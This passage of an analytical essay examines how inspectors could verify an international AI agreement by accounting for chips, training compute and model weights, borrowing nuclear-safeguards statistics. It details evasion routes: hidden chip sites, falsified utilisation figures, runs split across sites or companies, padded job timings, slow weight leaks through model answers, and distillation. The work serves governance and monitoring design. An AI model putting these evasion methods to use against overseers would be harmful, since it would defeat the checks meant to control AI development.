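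All this assumes that the owner isn't trying to hide the site. A government could put the chips underground, or in a factory that already uses a lot of power and cooling. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that active concealment could hide 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although the upper end would be difficult. A larger site also needs more staff, any of whom might reveal it.

How much a hidden site matters depends on the agreement's limit on training runs. The table shows how long H100s running at 40 per cent of peak speed would take to reach three of the proposed limits.

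| Training runs banned above | 1,000 hidden H100s | 10,000 hidden H100s | 100,000 hidden H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 29 days | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10^25 FLOP | 10 months | 29 days | 3 days |
| 10^27 FLOP | 80 years | 8 years | 10 months |

Satellites would probably be good enough to check compliance with a limit of 10^27 FLOP, except by anyone who could conceal a very large site. But Scher and colleagues propose a limit of 10^24 FLOP, which an owner of undeclared chips could exceed within a month at a site that satellites cannot recognise. The owner could also divide the chips among several small sites and train one model across them, which is slower but becoming more practical.

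### Watching the factories

Future chips would be much easier to count, because so few companies can make them. TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips, according to If Anyone Builds It, the companion website to a 2025 book that calls for an international halt to the development of superintelligent AI. Two or three plants probably make most of the processors for AI chips. Two or three companies dominate the supply of the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside the processor, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines needed for the most advanced chips. The website suggests monitoring the memory and processor factories and every later step up to server assembly.

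Koopmanschap and Barten think this would work with today's technology, since a secret factory for advanced AI chips would be too large and complex to build unnoticed. If every new chip went straight from a monitored factory to a monitored data centre, inspectors would have to search for hidden sites only once, when the agreement began. If monitoring proved impossible, governments could stop production.

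Accounting for chips in a factory is more like accounting for plutonium in a plutonium plant than for chips in a data centre, because the factory scraps chips that fail testing. Suppose a packaging plant starts work on 10 million chips a year and scraps 5 per cent of them. If its manager reports scrapping 5.1 per cent, he can take 10,000 working chips, and the change in the scrap rate would be far too small for anyone to notice.

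Inspectors could avoid this by treating the chips as items before testing rather than after. If each chip already had a readable identifier, the plant would have to present every failed one for destruction, and the inspectors could retest a random sample to confirm that they had failed.

Memory makers' shipping records provide a second check on the number of chips. A Blackwell chip uses eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory. If the memory makers shipped 80 million stacks and the packaging plants reported 9.9 million chips, 800,000 stacks would be left over, enough for another 100,000 chips. Some would be in stock and some would have been spoiled during assembly, so this comparison could find a large diversion but not a small one. A cheat would also have to falsify the records of at least two companies, possibly in different countries.

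None of this would reveal chips hidden before monitoring began. They would introduce an unknown error into the opening stock and every later balance. The problem would shrink over time, because Epoch AI puts the typical life of an AI chip at three to six years. But an owner saving chips for one forbidden training run might make them last longer by leaving them switched off.

The inspectors in South Africa could look back 15 years only because the plant had kept records it was free to destroy. Governments could ask chipmakers now to preserve their production, testing and shipping records, long before agreeing on any limits. Nvidia shipped almost three times as much computing capacity in 2025 as in 2024, so records from the last few years would cover most of the chips in existence.

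Inspectors would need the same records from China. Epoch AI has to rely on outside analysts for its figures on Huawei's chips, and it assigns all of those chips to Chinese buyers because it has no evidence of significant sales elsewhere. If inspectors could enter TSMC's plants but not those of Huawei's suppliers, they would have serial numbers for the American side of the balance but only analysts' estimates for the Chinese side.

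## Accounting for training compute

Inspectors cannot detect a forbidden training run on declared chips by counting them, so they also need an account of the work the chips did.

Plutonium stays in its can, so an inspector who doubts a measurement can go back and repeat it. Nobody can store compute or measure it afterwards, so a compute account has no opening or closing stock. It is more like an electricity bill, and the nearest thing to a material balance is

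unexplained compute = chips × peak speed × time × utilisation − declared work

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) calls this compute accounting. If the declared work is genuine and uses nearly all the capacity, too little is left for a large hidden run. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes the same method for a company that wants to prove it has not trained a model above some limit.

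| Term | What it rests on | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | A count of serial numbers | The company, with checks by inspectors |
| Peak speed | The data sheet, for a given number format | The chipmaker |
| Time | Electricity meters on the servers, or billing records | Inspectors or the cloud provider |
| Utilisation | The company's logs, or experience with similar work | Mostly the company |
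| Declared work | The size of each model and the data it processed | The company |

The number of chips and how long they run are fairly easy to measure, since cloud providers already bill by the chip-hour. A chip's peak speed depends on the number format. An H100 is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so an inspector who assumes the wrong format will misestimate the training compute by a factor of two.

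Utilisation is much harder to estimate. Baker and colleagues put it between below 1 per cent and about 90 per cent, depending on the workload, hardware and programming. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) gives a range of 20 to 60 per cent for training language models. The company's logs would give a more precise figure, but a company that supplied both the utilisation and the declared work could choose figures that made the balance close every month.

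### One month at a large site

Suppose a site has 100,000 chips with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, and they run at 40 per cent utilisation. In 30 days, or 2.592 million seconds, they do

100,000 × 10^15 × 2,592,000 × 0.4 = 1.04 × 10^26 FLOP

If inspectors can estimate this total with a standard deviation of 5 per cent, and the declared work has no error, sigma is about 5 × 10^24 FLOP. By the 3.29-sigma rule, the smallest hidden run they can reliably detect is 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP, which is 17 times the limit Scher and colleagues propose for a training run.

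A hidden run of 10^24 FLOP would use slightly less than 1 per cent of the site's monthly compute, the equivalent of 965 chips working full time. That amount is only 0.19 sigma, so a test with a 5 per cent false-alarm probability would detect the run about 7 per cent of the time.

| Standard deviation of the total | Smallest detectable run | Chance of detecting 10^24 FLOP | Chance of detecting 10^25 FLOP |
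|---|---|---|---|
| 29% | 9.8 × 10^25 FLOP | 5% | 9% |
| 5% | 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP | 7% | 61% |
| 1% | 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP | 25% | over 99% |
| 0.3% | 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP | 94% | over 99% |

The 29 per cent row applies when inspectors know only that utilisation was between 20 and 60 per cent. They could miss a hidden training run that used almost as much compute as the site's total for that month.

To catch a run of 10^24 FLOP reliably, inspectors would have to keep their error to about 0.3 per cent. If utilisation was 40 per cent, they would have to know it to within about a tenth of a percentage point. The IAEA's standard for a reprocessing plant is 1 per cent. A cluster's speed also varies by more than 0.3 per cent in a day. Baker and colleagues cite Meta's Llama 3 model, where throughput varied by 1 to 2 per cent with the time of day. If better training methods forced an agreement to lower its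 limit, the error would have to be smaller still.

### Official and outside estimates

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, so companies have to estimate the figure. The European Commission (2025) explains how in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*. Companies can multiply chips, time, peak speed and utilisation, as in the balance above, or they can work from the model itself:

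training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers in the model weights, and tokens are the pieces of text the model learns from. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to run the model forwards and four for the backward pass, which works out how to adjust the weights. In one of the Commission's examples, a model with 3.8 billion parameters is trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, which takes 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. In another, training took 370,000 hours on H100s, which comes to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP at an assumed 50 per cent utilisation.

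The estimate has to be "accurate within an overall error margin of 30% of the reported estimate". A company that reports 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the threshold, could therefore have used almost 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP and still be within the margin. This margin seems reasonable for deciding which models need closer attention, especially as companies often have to estimate before training ends. It is far too loose for a balance, because 30% of the example site's monthly compute is 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP, enough for 31 runs of 10^24 FLOP.

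In a study for the Commission's research centre, Erben and colleagues report that the two methods usually agree, and differ by at most a factor of two even when outsiders have to guess some of the inputs. For the largest Llama 3.1 model, the simple formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP and a more detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10^25. The 6 per cent gap is small for their purpose, as they say, but it amounts to 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP.

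The Commission's figure also covers only part of the chips' work. It includes generating private synthetic data, even samples the company discards, but companies may leave out safety tests, failed experiments and repeated calculations. Even an honest company will therefore declare less computation than its chips performed, and inspectors would need a separate account of the rest.

Outsiders know even less about how much compute developers have used. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates the capacity available to the leading developers, which is an upper limit on their use. OpenAI said it had about 1.9 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts this into 1.74 million H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent range of 1.25 to 2.19 million, by assuming that OpenAI's chips resemble the mix Nvidia was selling. A second estimate, based on OpenAI's reported spending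 on cloud computing, gives 1.64 million. The two methods agree less well for the end of 2024, giving 384,000 and 506,000.

The range for 2025 spans 940,000 H100-equivalents. That many chips, running at 40 per cent of peak speed, would perform 10^24 FLOP in 45 minutes.

### Operations done twice

During the backward pass, a chip needs intermediate results from the forward pass. Storing them all takes a lot of memory, so companies often discard some and recalculate them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of a company that declares a run of 10^25 FLOP when its chips did 1.5 × 10^25.

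If a company repeats the whole forward pass once, each token takes eight operations per parameter instead of six. At the example site, a quarter of the month's operations, or 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP, would be repeats. A company that falsely claimed to repeat the forward pass could use those operations for something else.

Baker and colleagues suggest avoiding the problem by accounting for chip-hours and counting only unique operations:

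chip-hours accounted for = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × best achievable utilisation)

A company that repeats calculations then gets no credit for them. The difficulty is choosing the best achievable utilisation. The example site has 72 million chip-hours in a month, and at 40 per cent utilisation its declared 1.04 × 10^26 FLOP accounts for all of them. If the company's engineers have secretly reached 42 per cent, the same work takes only 68.6 million chip-hours, leaving 3.4 million, enough for a hidden 5.2 × 10^24 FLOP. If inspectors assume 50 per cent to be cautious, an honest company running at 40 per cent will have 14.4 million chip-hours it can't explain. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors could help such a company reach the assumed utilisation.

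Inspectors could instead estimate the total number of operations, including repeats, from physical measurements such as power use, and cap the number of repeats per unique operation. The strictest cap would ban repeats, which would make training considerably less efficient.

### Re-running a sample of declared work

Inspectors could also check samples of the work instead of adding up operations. During training, a company regularly saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint. Inspectors pick pairs of consecutive checkpoints at random, repeat the declared training from the earlier one and see whether they arrive at the later one. For inference, the use of a finished model, they re-run a random sample of prompts. Baker and colleagues propose doing this on a small cluster that both sides have secured, so that the company's data and weights don't leak.

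This turns a bulk problem into an item problem. Each piece either reproduces or doesn't, much as a can is either full or empty, so inspectors can use the sampling formula for cans of plutonium. Suppose the company declares a full month's work but never did 10^24 FLOP of it, because the chips were busy with a hidden run. For a 95 per cent chance of picking at least one false piece, inspectors need the following samples:

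| Size of a piece | Time on the whole site | Declared pieces | False pieces | Pieces to re-run | Share of the month's work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | 42 minutes | 1,037 | 10 | 269 | 26% |
| 10^22 FLOP | 4 minutes | 10,368 | 100 | 306 | 3% |
| 10^20 FLOP | 2.5 seconds | 1.04 million | 10,000 | 311 | 0.03% |

Inspectors would need about 3,000 chips for a month to re-run the four-minute pieces, but only 30 to re-run the smallest. However, with the smallest pieces, a company training one model on the whole site would have to save a checkpoint every 2.5 seconds, so they suit inference better than training.

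A re-run may not exactly match even an honestly reported computation, because chips can add numbers in a different order and round them differently. According to Baker and colleagues, companies can remove this variation from inference with little overhead, and in some training experiments the variation was small compared with the signs of cheating. They also warn that the method has had only limited testing.

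An inspector could rerun a false piece and still get the declared result. For example, a company could write "training" code that copies finished weights hidden in the data. It could also join the records of two different runs, so that only the join is false. A sample of 306 pieces out of 10,368 would include that join only 3 per cent of the time. Baker and colleagues therefore also want low-compute tests on every piece, such as checking whether the model has memorised the data it saw most recently.

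Re-running also cannot detect work the company never declared. If the company leaves the hidden run off the list and claims that its chips were slow, every piece on the list will still reproduce. Inspectors can partly solve this by sampling from the site's 72 million chip-hours and asking the company to show what each sampled chip-hour was used for. A hidden run of 10^24 FLOP would take up nearly 1 per cent of the chip-hours, so a sample of 311 would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one that the company would have to lie about.

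The company could respond by overstating how long its honest jobs took. If a job took 59 minutes and 25 seconds, it could report an hour and use the other 35 seconds for hidden training. The job would still reproduce perfectly, and the extra time would be within the 1 to 2 per cent by which a cluster's speed normally varies. This is like taking 8 g from every can of plutonium. Inspectors would again have to rely on averages, whose accuracy is limited by the systematic error in their timings.

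### Power meters and network taps

A power meter outside the company's control could help, since every operation uses energy, but the amount per operation varies widely. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured an Nvidia A100, an older AI chip, and found that each operation used from 0.8 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) for 8-bit arithmetic on zeros to 19.5 picojoules for 32-bit arithmetic on numbers that make the circuits switch a lot.

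A company can do its declared work cheaply, let inspectors assume it was expensive, and spend the difference on hidden work. Two things limit how much it can hide:

- the spare energy divided by the energy per hidden operation
- the spare time multiplied by the speed of the hidden work

The amount of hidden work is limited by the spare energy or the spare time, whichever allows less. Suppose the declared work uses 16-bit numbers and takes 42 per cent of the chip's capacity. It uses between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules per operation, while hidden 8-bit work can use as little as 0.51. The uncertainty about the declared work then leaves enough energy for hidden operations equal to 0.90 times the chip's full 16-bit capacity. Uncertainty about the chip's idle power adds 0.26, for a total of 1.16. The spare time allows the same amount, because 8-bit work runs at double speed in the remaining 58 per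 cent of the period.

This is a worst case, and a real chip may not be able to combine all the favourable conditions. A schedule that Kimpson and colleagues constructed could still hide at least 0.41 of capacity. If inspectors can also re-run the declared work under its original conditions, such as the same clock speed, the limit falls to 0.059. At full speed, the example site could do 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP a month, so even 0.059 of capacity would leave room for 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly as much as the balance with a 5 per cent error. The calculation also assumes that the meter is perfect and that the declared work took place.

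Power is much better at showing what kind of work a chip is doing. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, used a probe around the power cable of one H200 chip to distinguish training from inference and non-AI work. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) uses readings from the chips themselves, which a company might be able to falsify. Both methods rely on examples of forbidden work. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead recorded only permitted work on one H200 and raised an alarm when the current differed from those recordings. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, looked for training in the power use of a whole simulated data centre, where computing and communication alternate about once a second.

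| Source | Tested on | Ordinary training | Disguised training |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* | Nine types of chip | 98% accuracy | Detection as low as 43% |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | One H200 | 97% accuracy | At least 99% detection for three of four disguises |
| Kimpson | One H200 | At least 99.9% of five-second windows | All 188 hidden episodes, with one false alarm in 8.8 hours |
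| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated data centre | At least 96% detection, with 1% false alarms | At least 87% detection over a day, with 0.1% false alarms |

Kimpson's result is impressive for one chip, but false alarms would add up across many. A single false alarm is weak evidence for a rate, but if that rate held for 100,000 chips, inspectors would get about 270,000 false alarms a day. If 965 of those chips were doing hidden training, inspectors who put probes on 310 chips chosen at random would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of the 965, though they would still get about 850 false alarms a day. A training run that stayed on the same chips for a month would keep setting off the same alarms, which would help inspectors find it.

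Training mixed into the recordings of permitted work can also weaken the check. Kimpson sets the alarm threshold at a level that 5 per cent of the recorded windows exceed. When he added 18 windows of training to 340 windows of permitted work, the threshold rose so far that the check completely missed one form of disguised training. The check also raised fewer alarms on permitted work, so inspectors would have had no sign of a problem.

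The whole-site method would be easier to install because it needs only one modest meter. The company's best disguise was to vary the amount of work in each training step, which hid training in up to 73 per cent of five-minute windows. In small experiments, this also required 93 to 267 per cent more compute to train an equally good model, so the disguise would make the run larger and easier to find by other means.

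However, the large training run in the simulation uses 90 per cent of the site's AI power. With or without that run, the simulation also includes four small training runs, each using a little over 1 per cent of the power. The hidden run of 10^24 FLOP would be about the size of one of these, so this test gives little reason to think the meter would detect it.

Network taps would record the data passing between servers, and inspectors could compare it with the declared work. Baker and colleagues estimate that a single tap could fill a one-terabyte drive in 0.1 to 10 seconds, so the taps would have to keep random samples or analyse the data as it passed. Nobody yet knows how to use such data to establish that a cluster ran only the declared program.

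### Runs split across sites and months

Splitting a hidden run across sites makes it much harder to detect with a balance. If a company hides 10^25 FLOP at the example site, a monthly balance with a 5 per cent error has a 61 per cent chance of detecting it. If the company spreads the run over ten such sites, each balance has only a 7 per cent chance of detecting its site's share. The chance of an alarm at at least one site is 53 per cent, but it would be 40 per cent even if the company had hidden nothing.

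Adding the ten balances and testing the total gives a 15 per cent chance of detection at a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, if the sites' errors are independent. If inspectors make the same mistake about utilisation at every site, the chance falls back to 7 per cent.

Splitting a run over time has a similar effect. A hidden run of 10^24 FLOP done in one day would take 29 per cent of the company's work that day, and a daily balance would show it at almost six standard deviations. Spread over a month, the same run would take only 1 per cent of each day's work, and over a year less than 0.1 per cent.

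As with missing chips, inspectors are more likely to detect hidden compute split across sites if they sample all the sites as one. If the company covers the hidden 10^25 FLOP with false declarations, 311 small re-runs across the ten sites are still enough for a 95 per cent chance of detection.

None of these methods would catch a company, or a group of companies, that split a training run into parts and declared each part truthfully. Ten companies could train the same model in turn, each using 10^23 FLOP and starting from the previous company's final weights. Every declaration would be correct and well below a limit of 10^24 FLOP, but the total compute used to train the final model would reach that limit.

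To prevent this, inspectors need to keep accounts for each model as well as for each site. The Commission's guidelines already require something similar, since a company must count the compute used to produce any existing weights that it builds on or merges into its model. If it merged ten models that each took 10^25 FLOP to train, the total would be 10^26 FLOP. Erben and colleagues had recommended counting only the largest of the ten, although they recognised that companies could use this to hide compute.

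Inspectors need a run's starting weights to repeat the training. They can also check whether those weights are the final weights of an earlier declared run or, for a new model, random numbers. Starting weights that are neither would suggest undeclared training. The check works only if inspectors can compare records from different companies and countries. Erben and colleagues warn that a company could evade a cloud provider's checks by dividing its work among several providers. They also warn that about three-quarters of data centres are outside Europe, and that EU regulators would need other governments' help to see the records there.

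## Custody of model weights

To check whether a training run started from someone else's weights, inspectors need to know who has had access to those weights. They cannot learn this from a material balance, because copying a file removes nothing from the stock.

Suppose a company keeps a model on six servers. On Tuesday an employee copies the file onto a portable drive and takes it home. On Friday the books list six copies, and the staff find six:

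MUF = 6 + 0 − 0 − 6 = 0

MUF would also be zero if the employee had never accessed the servers. Copies can be counted without measurement error, but this loss never enters the balance, so a lower alarm threshold or a shorter balance period would not help detect it.

Balances do not work for model weights because a file can be in any number of places at once. They work for plutonium and chips because the same gram or chip cannot be in two places, and for computing time because the same hour on a chip cannot be used for both a hidden job and a declared one.

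The employee has made a seventh copy that was never recorded, which is more like undeclared production than diversion. The nuclear equivalent would be a secret reactor, which takes years to build and is hard to hide. Copying a 1-terabyte file takes about 13 minutes over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection, and the copy fits on a pocket-sized drive.

A single undeclared copy of the weights is also a complete loss. Someone diverting 8 kg of plutonium from 1 kg cans has to empty eight of them, and inspectors need to find only one of the eight to detect the diversion. But if one of a company's 10,000 storage servers holds an undeclared copy, inspectors have to search 9,000 servers for a 90 per cent chance of finding it.

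A thief may not need the whole file. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND, notes that models still perform decently when each weight is shortened to 4 bits. Many models also use only some of their weights for any given input, and a quarter of the file might be enough to provide dangerous capabilities. RAND therefore advises companies to assume that the effective size of the weights is at most a tenth of the file size. By that rule, the significant quantity for a 1-terabyte model would be at most 100 gigabytes.

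### Accountancy and custody

Accountancy establishes how much of something is present, while custody concerns who could have had access to it. Nuclear inspectors use seals and cameras to avoid repeating measurements, and if a seal breaks, they can measure the container's contents again. Checking a file of model weights after a camera failure shows only that the file is still there, so if the failure lasted 13 minutes, no later inspection can rule out that someone copied it.

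Discovering a theft afterwards is also less useful for model weights than for plutonium. A state needs one to three weeks to turn plutonium oxide into weapon parts, and somebody might recover the material in that time. A thief with enough chips can run a stolen model almost immediately, and recovering the stolen drive would not show whether anyone had made more copies.

The security measures that companies publish are mostly meant to stop thieves. An international agreement would also have to deal with a company or government that secretly keeps an extra copy of its own model. In that case, the inspectors would suspect the same people who run the servers and write the access records.

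*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, describes a similar problem when one state gives another AI knowledge or resources. The receiving state can hardly prove that nobody will copy or resell them. It can show inspectors its rules and staff procedures, but it can't prove that it has shown them everything. Harack and colleagues think it would be comparatively easy to account for all of the world's most advanced AI hardware, but extremely difficult to account for everyone who might know a particular fact.

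### Registers, access records and keys

A register can list each authorised copy and the machine that holds it. Under RAND's recommendations, a company with strong security would keep weights in a few central places. Several people, including a senior executive, would have to approve each new full copy, and at most 20 people would be able to make one.

Inspectors can check which model a file contains by computing a hash, a short code derived from the file's contents. But identical copies have identical hashes, so a hash cannot distinguish an authorised copy from an extra one, whereas a serial number distinguishes two chips. The register therefore has to rely on the serial numbers of the servers and drives. If a drive is missing, inspectors have a real discrepancy to investigate. They may also find an extra copy on a machine they search.

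Access records show who has opened the files. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes a system in which employees who need access to weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission expires automatically. Inspectors could check a sample of these requests. If 10 of 2,000 requests in a year gave false reasons, a sample of 518 would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them. The sample would not include anyone who had reached the weights without making a request.

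Encryption could make item accountancy possible again. An encrypted copy is useless without the key, so inspectors could track keys instead of files. RAND recommends generating the key inside a protected part of the processor and never letting it leave. The chip would then run only approved code, which decrypts the weights and releases only the model's answers. If nobody could extract the key, inspectors could count the places where the model could run by counting the chips.

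Current chips do not quite achieve this. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) notes that the makers of commercial AI chips do not promise protection against physical attack. In Nvidia's Blackwell chips, part of the protection also depends on a separate processor. A company that trained a model before inspectors arrived could already have saved an unencrypted copy.

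### How fast weights could leave

If nobody can carry a drive out of the building, a thief has to send the weights over the network, where inspectors can measure how much data leaves. Suppose a model has one trillion weights of one byte each, or 1 terabyte in all. The site sends its customers 400 gigabytes of text a day. Inspectors can confirm that the model really produced 99 per cent of it, but cannot explain the remaining 4 gigabytes. If all of the unexplained data were stolen weights, then

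days to leak the model = size of the weights ÷ (daily outflow × unexplained share)

This gives 1,000 ÷ (400 × 0.01), or 250 days. The last column of the table uses RAND's assumption that a tenth of the file might be enough.

| Daily outflow | Unexplained share | Time to leak 1 terabyte | Time to leak 100 gigabytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 GB | 100% (no checks) | 2.5 days | 6 hours |
| 400 GB | 1% | 250 days | 25 days |
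| 400 GB | 0.5% | 500 days | 50 days |
| 400 GB | 0.1% | 7 years | 250 days |
| 40 GB | 1% | 7 years | 250 days |

Cutting the outflow to a tenth has the same effect as cutting the unexplained share to a tenth. The limit has to cover all the sites that hold the model together, because a thief with access to ten of them could copy a different tenth of the file from each and have the whole file in 25 days.

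A leak of this kind resembles a protracted loss of plutonium, with 0.4 per cent of the model leaving each day hidden among ordinary discrepancies. Inspectors can detect smaller leaks if they know the discrepancy rate at an honest site. Suppose that rate is 1 per cent, and their estimate of it has a systematic error with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. By the 3.29-sigma rule, they could reliably detect a leak of 0.33 per cent of the outflow, or about 1.3 gigabytes a day. A thief who stayed just below that limit would need more than two years to take the whole file. Checking more answers would not lower the limit. If the leak had started before inspectors estimated the honest rate, their estimate would include it.

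An account of model weights never starts afresh, because unexplained outflow keeps adding up for as long as the company uses the model. A plutonium account does so at each stocktaking, which shows how much plutonium is present now, whatever happened before. With 4 gigabytes a day unexplained, inspectors could rule out the loss of the whole file for only 250 days, or the loss of a tenth of it for 25.

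A company may not mind a leak that takes years, because the model could be obsolete by the time the thief has all of it. An agreement that restricts a model because it is dangerous cannot rely on obsolescence, since the model will be just as dangerous after a better one exists.

Baker and colleagues suggest that in extreme cases inspectors could demand that a company switch off its computing clusters during an investigation. After an alarm about weights, this would stop any leak over the network while inspectors looked for the cause, though it would be expensive for the company.

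### Published limits on leakage

Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, worked out how much data a compromised server could leak through a model's answers. In their scheme, a separate, trusted server re-runs a random sample of the answers. Honest re-runs sometimes differ slightly, so the checks must allow small differences, and an attacker can leak data only within that allowance. On a model with 30 billion parameters, the checks reduced the possible leak to less than 0.5 per cent of what it would have been without them. They estimate that leaking a 1-terabyte model from a site sending 1,000 gigabytes a day would take more than 200 days with the checks, instead of about one day. At the site in the example above, it would take at least 500 days.

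The result depends on nobody tampering with the trusted server or the log of answers, predicting which answers the server will check, or getting data out by another route. These are conditions of custody, and a company that wanted to leak its own model could violate all of them unless inspectors controlled the equipment.

Checking answers continuously also multiplies false alarms, as frequent plutonium balances do. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) solves this problem with a running score that starts at 1. After each answer, the program multiplies the score by a number above or below 1, depending on how suspicious the answer looks. It chooses these numbers so that honest answers do not raise the score on average. The chance that an honest site's score ever reaches 200 is therefore at most 1 in 200 (0.5 per cent), however long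 the monitoring lasts. The paper allows another 0.5 per cent for errors in estimating how honest answers behave, which brings the maximum chance of a false alarm to 1 per cent.

In tests on four models, the score caught every simulated leak by an attacker with limited knowledge of the system, typically after 6 to 14 answers. It missed some slower leaks by a better-informed attacker within the 250 answers of the test. Those leaks carried at most a few hundredths of a bit per token, so leaking 1 terabyte from the example site would take several years. The method cannot prevent the loss of something small, such as a password or an encryption key, so it makes sense to keep keys in hardware that the server cannot read, especially if a thief might already have an encrypted copy of the weights.

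### Security measures

RAND interviewed 32 experts and set out five levels of security for model weights. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | More than a password for sensitive accounts |
| 2 | Opportunistic professionals | Encrypted storage on servers only, records of all access, searches for stray copies |
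| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | A few central stores, interfaces that make copying difficult, approval for each full copy |
| 4 | Most operations by leading state-backed hackers | Hardware limits on all outgoing data, encryption during use, logs that nobody can edit |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Complete isolation from outside networks except for production use, supervised access for everyone |

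In 2024 RAND thought level 5 was not yet achievable and would probably require help from national security agencies. Thiergart and colleagues wrote their draft standard for a task force that wants AI companies to be able to reach level 5 by 2028 or 2029.

For level 4, RAND suggests limiting all outgoing data to a fraction of the weights' size per year, for example 5 per cent. At that rate, the 1-terabyte model would take 20 years to leak, and a tenth of it would take two. But the limit would allow only 50 gigabytes a year, which the example site sends out in three hours, so a company could not serve customers on that scale. RAND's experts disagreed strongly about such limits. Some thought companies could adopt them with little effect on legitimate use, while others thought they would be ineffective and would severely harm legitimate use.

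The limit is more practical for a model that a company uses only internally. Thiergart and colleagues consider a company that uses AI to automate its own research. They acknowledge that a limit works only if the weights are much larger than the outputs that must leave. The company could reduce those outputs by removing the model's intermediate reasoning from its answers. Any transfer above the limit would travel on encrypted drives, which guards can count and escort like other items.

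A low limit would also make hidden training harder. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes connections that can carry a model's text answers but not the much larger flow of data needed to train a model across several sites.

In May 2025, Anthropic introduced more than 100 new security controls, including what it called preliminary limits on outgoing data. It hoped eventually to make these limits tight enough that an attacker could hardly remove the weights before someone noticed. The security standard it was meeting did not cover sophisticated insiders or governments that target the company specifically, two threats that an agreement between rival governments would have to consider.

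### Proof of deletion

An agreement might require a company to delete a model. Inspectors would learn very little from seeing the file disappear from a list, because computers often remove the entry and leave the data in place. A better test is to fill the whole device with data the inspectors supply.

Suppose the weights were a 1-terabyte file on an 8-terabyte drive. Inspectors would send the drive 8 terabytes of random numbers, which cannot be compressed, and then ask for blocks from random positions. If the drive still held the file, an eighth of the random data would be missing. Each request would have a one-in-eight chance of revealing this, so 23 requests would detect it with 95 per cent probability. If the company had kept only 80 gigabytes of the weights, 299 requests would give the same probability.

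Inspectors have to know the drive's true capacity, because a drive labelled 8 terabytes that actually holds 10 could store both the random data and the weights. They also have to disconnect it from other machines that could store some of the random data. At a data centre, they would need to test all the storage at once or watch all of it until testing ends. Otherwise staff could move the weights onto a machine that had already passed.

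Even a perfect test shows only that the tested devices no longer hold the file. It doesn't cover a drive that an employee took home. To conclude that the model no longer exists, inspectors would need evidence that every copy made since the end of training had stayed on a device they had tested or destroyed.

If every copy of the weights was encrypted with a key that never left one secure chip, crushing that chip destroys the key and makes all the copies unreadable, including stolen ones. Inspectors would still have to trust that nobody had saved an unencrypted copy or extracted the key. The company could also train the model again from the same data and code, but the chip and compute accounts might reveal the repeated computation.

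### Learning from a model's answers

Someone can also copy much of what a model does without obtaining its weights. In distillation, a developer collects a model's answers and trains another model to imitate them. The new model has different weights, so a search for the original's hash would not find it.

A rival that collected a million answers of 1,000 tokens each would have about 4 gigabytes of text, at about 4 bytes per token, or 1 per cent of what the example site sends out in a day. Checks on outgoing data would find nothing wrong, because the model did produce every answer and a re-run would confirm it. Training a 70-billion-parameter model once on these answers would take about 4 × 10^20 FLOP, which 16 H100s could do in 18 hours at 40 per cent of peak speed. That is far below the 10^22 FLOP at which Scher and colleagues want monitoring to begin. How much of the original model's ability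 the rival would gain depends on the task and on the model it started with.

RAND recommends watching for customers whose questions look like an attempt at distillation, adding up their activity across sessions and accounts, and limiting how fast each account can use the model. At 100 tokens per second, one account would take 116 days to collect a billion tokens, but 100 accounts would take only 28 hours. The company therefore has to recognise that the accounts belong together, and a large, honest customer may look much like someone distilling the model.

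Research ideas are even harder to control. A later RAND report notes that insights into building better models can leak through a conversation or a glance at a screen. Baker and colleagues prefer to account for computing power partly because chips and data centres take up much more space than training data and algorithms.

### Weights that are already public

RAND sees no value in securing particular copies of a model's weights once the developer has published them or they have leaked onto the public internet. In 2024 it wrote that the weights of at least one leading model, and perhaps a second, had already leaked this way.

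A register would need to list models with published weights separately, since finding one on an undeclared machine would not suggest theft. Inspectors could still compare the starting weights of a declared training run with the published file, and count the compute used to train the original model towards the new model's total. But they could not find everyone who had downloaded the weights, so an agreement could restrict use of the model only through the chips people use to run it or train it further.

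## The argument for borrowing safeguards statistics, premise by premise

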